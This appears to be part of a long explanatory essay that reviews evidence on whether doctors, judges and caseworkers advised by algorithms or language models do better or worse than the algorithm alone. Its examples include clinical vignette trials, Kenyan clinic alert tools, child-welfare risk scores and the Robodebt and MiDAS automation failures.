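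The second trial concerned what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. A doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or order only repeat scans if the patient has a short time to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five such vignettes, again with or without GPT-4. Doctors earned points for each answer they gave that an expert panel had listed as reasonable, and a score of 40 percent on this scale is not a failing grade.

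In the third study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions testing their knowledge of skin disease, 736 decisions in all. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer and could change her own. The assistant searches textbooks, guidelines and case reports and cites what it finds. It used Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone can download.

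| Study | Doctors | What the score measures | Doctor alone | Doctor with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 92 | Reasonable answers given | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | Correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

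Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 87 percent in their results and 90 percent in their abstract. The 87.5 percent in the last row is calculated from Chanda's counts. The assistant was wrong in 48 of the 521 decisions that the doctors first got right, and right in 171 of the 215 that they first got wrong, so it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

Doctors with a model did not score higher than the model alone in any of the four studies. In Everett's trial and the treatment trial, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so giving doctors the last word may not have lowered scores. Neither result is evidence of complementarity, though, because a hospital that cared only about these scores would have done as well with the model alone.

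### What made the advice more useful

Everett's doctors gained 7 to 10 points from the model, compared with 2 in the original diagnosis trial, which used the same cases and scoring. The obvious explanation is that Everett's trial gave the model the whole case and put the two opinions side by side, but a year had also passed, and more than a third of Everett's doctors were frequent users of generative AI. The 75 percent for doctors alone comes from the first answers of the group that then consulted the model, so some of their gain may come from looking at the case a second time.

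Whether the doctor or the model gave an opinion first made less difference. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 3 points higher overall, which could be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes well-calibrated doctors as forming their own hypotheses before consulting the system. That may protect their independence, but it did not produce better answers in this trial.

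The doctor's answer also seems to have influenced the model. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering what the doctor had written, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If the doctor's answer did influence the model's, the model's opinion is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

Citations had large effects in Chanda's study, both helpful and harmful. When doctors were wrong and the assistant was right, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought at least one cited source supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they thought none did. When doctors were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited source supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did.

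Doctors can reasonably look for a source that seems to support the assistant's answer, since the assistant was right on 93 percent of the questions where most of the doctors rating it found one and 66 percent of the others. But in the 219 decisions where only the doctor or only the assistant was right at first, the doctors would have done better by always accepting the assistant's answer. The assistant was right in 171 of them, and the doctors' final answers were right in 141. In 75 of the 219, the doctor found no support for the assistant's answer. The assistant was still right in 50 of these, and the doctors' final answers were right in 40.

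Evidence on training is indirect, because none of these trials compared trained doctors with untrained ones. The doctors in the treatment trial received basic instruction in using GPT-4 and gained more than those in the diagnosis trial, who received none. But *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the two trials also differed in their tasks, information and scoring. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Training may help doctors get better answers from a model without helping them recognise bad ones.

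### Alerts in live clinics

Penda Health is a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. At first, Penda's clinicians had to click a button to get a model's feedback. They did so in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried giving them advice without waiting for them to ask.

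The second version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers an optional comment. A red alert opens on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but she still makes the decision. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

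*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

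Several of the study's authors work for Penda or OpenAI. The error counts are also uncertain, because the reviewers judged care from the clinicians' notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the drop in errors may therefore come from fuller notes rather than better care. When GPT-4.1 did the grading, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose to 22 percent.

In a later trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group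 with the tool and 2.0 percent in the other group.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Failures were rare, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less to improve. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in events such as hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients.

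The trial also contains the best evidence from live care on how clinicians respond to a model's warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716. At least 521 of those unjustified responses must have been among the 805 cases in which clinicians did not fully follow the advice, even if the panel also faulted all 195 cases in which they did.

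That is a poor record for the clinicians' judgement, but the experts reviewed the cases afterwards and may not have known, for example, that a patient could not afford a test. Neither Penda study had a group in which the model's advice took effect without a clinician's agreement. The studies therefore measure what the advice adds to clinicians' work, but how much harm results from letting clinicians reject it remains unknown.

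### What a written case leaves out

Goh and colleagues replaced giveaway terms in their diagnostic vignettes with plain descriptions. "Livedo reticularis", for instance, became a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the cases harder, but someone had still noticed the rash and decided it was worth reporting. In a clinic, the doctor has to do that. Goh and colleagues make this point themselves and warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

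The objection is especially strong against the comparison between the model and the doctor who uses it. A vignette gives both the same facts, so the doctor has no private information, like Professor X's broken leg. These trials therefore measure the drawbacks of giving doctors the last word in a setting that excludes one of its main benefits. They still show that doctors often fail to use good advice about facts that they and the model share, but the model's lead could be smaller, or even reversed, with a patient in the room.

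Models can now collect some of those facts themselves. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes systems that take a patient's history by conversation, and notes that a doctor must also choose tests, agree on a plan with the patient and follow the illness over time. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with five AI systems in 150 simulated consultations in Polish, where the results depended on the questions each asked. That design answers part of the objection, but the study had no group of doctors working with a model, so it cannot show whether giving doctors the last word improves or worsens the results.

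The scoring may also favour models. In the treatment trial, graders gave points for reasonable answers and took none away for wrong ones, and GPT-4 often writes longer answers than doctors. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors with GPT-4 may have scored higher just because they wrote more. This is less of a problem in the diagnosis trials, which limited the number of diagnoses and next steps.

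Another concern is that the models may have seen Chanda's questions in training, because they came from existing question sets. On open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports, Llama 4 with the search tool scored 62 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81 percent on the same questions and 93 percent on the older multiple-choice ones. The change of format makes the drop hard to interpret, but the doctors were probably checking an assistant on questions that unusually favoured it. The difference between the two models also shows how quickly a result for one of them can go out of date.

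The effect on patients remains the largest gap in the evidence. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, still describe the effects of such tools on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain. The vignette trials also lasted about an hour per doctor, while a clinician may use a tool for years and might come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

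During Korom's study at Penda's clinics, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had the tool. They may have improved, or they may have learned what to write to avoid the alert.

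## Why can a person advised by a better algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone?

None of the four groups of doctors who worked with a language model scored higher than the model did alone, and some scored clearly lower. A doctor who has the model's answer can score lower than the model only by overriding that answer.

Suppose a decision has two options and both kinds of error are equally bad. A person overrides the algorithm *n* times, and a share *q* of those overrides are right. Each right override turns an error into a correct decision, and each wrong one does the reverse, so the number of correct decisions changes by

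*nq* − *n*(1 − *q*) = *n*(2*q* − 1)

Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides it in 120 of them, and a third of her overrides are right. She corrects 40 of the algorithm's errors and introduces 80 new ones, so 860 decisions are correct and accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent. She would have needed to be right in 60 of the 120 overrides to match the algorithm's accuracy.

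Getting half of her overrides right is hard because the algorithm is right in most of the cases she could override. If she chose 120 cases at random, only about 12 of her overrides would be right. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so to get half right she must be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. In the example, she overrode 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations (40 percent) and 80 of the 900 correct ones (9 percent), which makes her about 4.5 times as likely. That would have been enough to improve on an algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time. With one that is right 98 percent of the time, she would have to be 49 times as likely. A person can therefore go from helping to harming as the algorithm improves, even if she is no worse at spotting errors than before.

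How often a judge's overrides must be right changes when the errors are not equally bad. Let a missed offender count 1 and a needless jailing count *w*, as before. A judge who jails people against recommendations to release breaks even when *q* = *w* / (1 + *w*), and one who releases people against recommendations to detain breaks even when *q* = 1 / (1 + *w*). If a needless jailing does half as much harm as a missed offender, she needs to be right in a third of her extra detentions and two thirds of her extra releases to break even.

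### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi proved a general version of this rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they agree on, the pair does better than either would alone exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. They also counted overrides in seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and made a final decision. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

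| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 45% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 48% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 69% |
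| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

By arithmetic, accuracy rises above the AI's when the last column is over 50 percent and falls below it otherwise. The share was under half in all four studies where the AI was stronger and over half in all three where the clinicians were, which the arithmetic does not guarantee. Five of the AI systems were simulated, including all four that beat the clinicians, and simulated systems may not make the same kinds of mistake as real ones. The spinal X-ray study had only seven orthopaedic surgeons and 12 images.

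### The same pattern across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of such comparisons. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, each the difference between two average scores in standard deviations (a statistic called *g*).

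People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range from −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI was stronger than the people, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95 percent of the systems the person made the final decision, so these results mostly apply to people advised by AI and provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

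Two results that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss suggest why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. One research team tested people on fake hotel reviews and on photographs of birds, with the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both, so people had equal room to correct it. On the reviews, people got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, which means wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by 4 in every 100 reviews. On the birds, people got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI, so right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in every 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.

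Results varied widely around the average, and the test is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is often partly the result of luck. The review also scored most experiments on overall accuracy. It acknowledges that a person who prevented a few disastrous errors but made many small ones would score poorly on that measure.

The studies are also old by the standards of the field. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the review found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, but newer data do not show that combinations are catching up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20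 without eight outlying experiments). Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone.

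### Inconsistency and vivid cases

Psychologists have found that experts' judgments are inconsistent, and some overrides result from this inconsistency. These overrides are unrelated to whether the algorithm is wrong, so they correct an error only as often as the algorithm makes one.

The 120 overrides in the invented example could include both sound exceptions and lapses. Suppose 40 of them rest on a solid reason and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other 80 are lapses and are right 10 percent of the time. The person then gets 32 + 8 = 40 right, the same third as before. Her sound exceptions alone would have raised accuracy from 90 to 92.4 percent, but the lapses bring it down to 86 percent. Grove and Meehl raised this possibility in 1996.

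*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) shows how far people can fall behind a formula that uses the same facts. Participants, mostly young people at a university laboratory, used eight facts from each application to forecast how well business students had done. Their forecasts correlated .16 with the actual results, compared with .53 for a statistical model built from the same data. Poor or inconsistent weighting of the facts could explain the gap. Admissions officers would presumably have done better than these participants.

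A vivid case can distort overrides in one direction. After an unrelated violent case, the mid-Atlantic bail judges became stricter mainly with defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk. If such defendants have a 10 percent chance of misconduct, jailing them prevents misconduct one time in ten. By the break-even formula above, that is worthwhile only if a needless jailing does less than a ninth as much harm as a missed offender. A judge might hold that view, but it wouldn't explain why she became stricter after the violent case.

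### Counting the same evidence twice

A calm, consistent person can still make the radiologists' mistake of treating the algorithm's opinion as independent of her own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how strong two independent opinions can be together. In it, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. After two flags based on independent evidence, it is 83.1 percent.

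If the doctor and the AI both based their flags on the same blood test and read it the same way, the second flag adds nothing, and the chance that the patient is ill is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83 percent, and may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, so Amin and colleagues built a model in which the overlap can vary. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a number of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses three test results and the doctor has seen two of them, λ is two thirds. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* that of the person's own information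 and *a* that of the AI's. The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate:

- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)
- person with AI, treating the two as independent: 1 / *T* + 2λ*a* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

Without overlap, the loss in the last line would be 1 / *T*, lower than either of the others. The second term is the penalty for overlap, which arises partly because the AI has less to add and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice. The table gives the losses when *p* and *h* are both 1 and λ is two thirds, and compares this person with one who allows for the overlap perfectly.

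| Precision of the AI's information | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Person with AI, reasoning perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

In the top row the AI is weak, and the person does slightly worse with its advice than she would without it. In the middle row the AI is as good as she is, and together they do better than either would alone, despite her mistake. In the bottom row the AI is better than she is, and its advice still helps her, but the AI would do better alone. With these numbers, advice makes her do worse when the AI's precision is below 0.67, and the AI does best alone when its precision is above about 1.11.

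In general, advice makes the person do worse when *a* is less than (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1). If she already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the right-hand side is negative, so advice can't make her do worse. When *p* and *h* are equal and she has more than three quarters of the AI's clues, the pair never beats the better of the two, so the AI should take over as soon as it is more accurate than she is.

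A better AI does not solve the problem. If an AI improves by drawing more clues from the same pool, such as written records, the share of its clues that the person already has stays roughly the same, and λ does not change. In the model, a person who keeps counting the shared clues twice therefore does worse than a sufficiently good AI at any degree of overlap, while a perfect reasoner never does. A new source, such as a sensor that measures something the person can't observe, would lower the overlap.

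This is a theory, and Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap in real work to future research. It also assumes that the person gives the AI's evidence full weight. The radiologists who read chest X-rays gave it about a quarter of full weight, which reduces the harm from counting overlapping evidence twice.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Anyone who uses an algorithm that is right nine times in ten will soon see it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments on how people respond. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer. Some made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, some saw how a statistical model did on 15 applicants, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own next ten forecasts or on the model's.

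People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. Across the experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People did not reliably lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. They were still reluctant to choose the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride explains at most part of the reluctance.

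Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Their participants had to choose one forecaster for every case, so the experiments did not measure overrides. But someone who distrusts an algorithm because it made a mistake last week will override it more often this week. Knowing about that mistake does little to help her find new ones, so her extra overrides will succeed about as often as lapses do.

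Researchers disagree about how common the aversion is. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 result with a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2025), a later meta-analysis of 163 studies tried to reconcile the two and found that the choice depends on whether people think the AI is more capable and whether they think the decision calls for personal treatment. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 results on consumers, puts the average resistance at about a fifth of a standard deviation and attributes it in many cases to the way researchers study the question.

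Most experiments show people performance at only one point in time. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* that the preference for humans shrank significantly when participants saw both the human and the AI improve over time. People may forgive an algorithm's mistakes more readily if they think it learns from them.

### Rubber-stamping

The opposite failure is automation bias. In its extreme form, rubber-stamping, the person approves whatever the algorithm recommends. Rubber-stamping can't explain why an advised person does worse than the algorithm, although writers on human oversight often treat it as the main danger. Someone who never overrides the algorithm is exactly as accurate as it is, and her employer pays for her time and gets no corrections. Rubber-stamping reduces accuracy when the algorithm is less accurate than she is, because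 she then gives up correct answers of her own.

In the knee study, Campagner and colleagues counted 238 cases in which radiologists rejected the AI's correct advice and kept their own wrong answer, and only 21 in which they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Rejecting correct advice was also the more common error in the other three studies where the AI was stronger, by ratios from about 6 to 1 up to 9 to 1.

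Campagner and colleagues read these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their numbers fit that reading poorly. When clinicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answers at least 84 percent of the time. The pairs did worse than the AI mainly because clinicians also kept their answers when they were wrong. However, all the clinicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first might defer to it more often.

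People most often gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in the bowel lesion study, which used a real AI that was weaker than the doctors. The 21 endoscopists did this in 540 of 1,494 cases, or 36 percent. They still beat the AI by seven points and their own unaided reading by three, because they were right to override it 1,199 times and wrong to do so 424 times.

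## When does a human decision-maker improve the result?

Some of the best field evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. American agencies receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. For each report, staff must decide quickly whether to send an investigator. A child may suffer further abuse if they wrongly dismiss a report, and a needless investigation frightens an innocent family.

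Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score for most of these reports. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. Its first version predicted whether a child would enter foster care or be reported again, and turned the forecasts into a score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score was 18 or higher, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

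### A fault that staff could work around

For more than a year, a software fault made some database queries return zero for facts that were in the records, so the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the original and the corrected scores.

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

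They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken mandatory flags, only slightly more than the 34 percent they overrode among all such flags.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still read the original records, which held the correct facts, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the study analyzed past decisions rather than an experiment. It is good evidence that people can protect a service from a broken data feed, but it doesn't show that they would do better than a score that worked properly.

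### Race and the score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the Allegheny score had made the decisions alone, with an investigation for every case scoring 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With staff deciding, it was 9. The county later supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, got these figures:

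| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The gap in the last row was already small before the tool was introduced, so staff seem to have prevented a disparity that the score would have added. There is little sign that the score helped them reduce their own disparity.

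The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members. Many thought the score relied too heavily on a family's past contact with public services and too little on the current allegation. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, quotes a worker saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Five workers also took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One gave the example of a white boy who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had never reported the family.

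A smaller racial gap is not necessarily a better result, because children in one group may really be in more danger. One would also need to know whether the score or the staff was right more often, and the answer reversed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the score alone was right in 51.0 percent of cases and the staff in 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the score was right in 48.4 percent and the staff in 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy.

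The measure of correctness was doubtful anyway. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or if somebody made another report within two months. But only the agency can remove a child, so an investigation can help cause the outcome that makes it look correct. Cheng and colleagues add that staff were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, rather than trying to predict either outcome.

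### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem by measuring harm with hospital records. Their trial ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people read each report, looked up the family's history and discussed the case until they agreed. For randomly chosen households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history and did not use the current allegation.

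The teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score. But children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not this way of combining them. When they counted distinct visits instead, the fall was 13 percent (*p* = 0.10), so the benefit is likely but not certain.

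The teams seem to have got this result by using the score to read the rest of the file better. They were not following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. But their notes more often mentioned who had custody and what had recently changed in the family. The children they did not investigate suffered less harm later than the children whom teams without the score passed over, which suggests that they had become better at recognising safe cases.

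Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation.

The law ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers simulated one that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, they made an assumption that favored the algorithm, in this case that no child would have been worse off if the algorithm had skipped an investigation that staff carried out. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated group under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, although the difference could be due to chance.

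This is about the strongest evidence of complementarity from a public service, but the algorithm had no information about the allegation, because the text of the calls never reached the state servers that ran the model. The allegation is often the most important fact in the case, and it sometimes determines by law whether the agency must investigate. Grimon and Mills think that keeping some facts for the staff may even have helped, because people knew what they could add. A model with access to the allegation might still have done better than the teams.

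The simulation is also relevant to whether agencies should require an investigation above a certain score. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.1 when teams had the tool. A compulsory rule would therefore have caught many of the children missed by teams without the tool, but few of those missed by teams with it.

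### Doctors who ignore medical guidelines

A medical guideline resembles a simple algorithm because it gives the same advice to everyone in the same situation. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors and their close family follow guidelines less often than other people do, using Swedish records covering 5.9 million people and 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. People with no doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for doctors and their partners, parents and children, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. The gap was 8.4 percentage points when only doctors themselves counted as experts. This suggests that carelessness is not the main reason experts depart from guidelines, since one might expect them to take more care when their own health is at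 stake.

Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't suit a particular patient. In line with this, the gap was smaller for drugs that are most clearly dangerous in pregnancy than for those with weaker warnings. A general liking for medicines doesn't explain the gap well, since it was similar for guidelines to take a drug and guidelines to avoid one.

The gap was largest, at 5.2 points, for antibiotics. Under those guidelines, patients start with a narrower drug for the sake of public health. A doctor may recognize this and choose what is best for her own child instead. That choice can be well informed and still leave the public worse off.

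Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure whether the people who departed from the guidelines were healthier as a result. They acknowledge that doctors may be overconfident, and cite other research in which practitioners' departures from prescribing guidelines led to worse results for patients. The study weakens the assumption that people depart from guidelines out of ignorance, but it can't show that they were right to do so.

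### Systems that were worse than their owners claimed

The algorithms compared so far had all been tested, but governments have also replaced human checks with software whose accuracy nobody had established. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Staff had previously examined mismatches between the income reported to the benefits agency and to the tax office. From 2016, software did most of this work by dividing a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

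Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Unless she could produce old payslips, she would get a bill.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

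Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The system could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, and it treated an unanswered online questionnaire as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the sum in dispute, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds. When the agency reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93 percent. A later review reversed 85 percent of about 40,000 such findings, and 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played a part.

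These figures are the share of accusations that were wrong, so they don't measure how much fraud the system missed. The cases that staff handled may also have been easier. Still, an error rate of 44 percent with human review is poor, and the 85 percent rate for automation is much worse.

Neither system contradicts Meehl's finding. The formulas in his studies had to predict recorded outcomes, whereas officials here acted on an assumption that they could have found to be wrong by checking it against a few hundred payslips. Whether a rule requiring human decisions makes results worse depends on how good the excluded algorithm is. If the only alternative is a system like MiDAS, requiring a person to check each accusation prevents harm. A claim that human authority makes results worse therefore needs evidence that the algorithm works on the cases it would decide.

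### Losing the skill to decide

A person can only correct a machine if she still knows how to do the task. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this problem in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The team compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

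The doctors may have come to depend on the highlights, but they may also have been tired or hurried. The study was observational, and the total number of examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Even in the examinations done with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Dependence on the AI does not easily explain that, but a change in workload or in the patients might.

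If the loss of skill is real, requiring a person to make the final decision would not prevent it. The Polish doctors always had the final say, and any decline happened while the AI was only advising them. Regular practice without the AI might preserve the skill, but doctors would miss more growths while practising.

### What a single comparison leaves out

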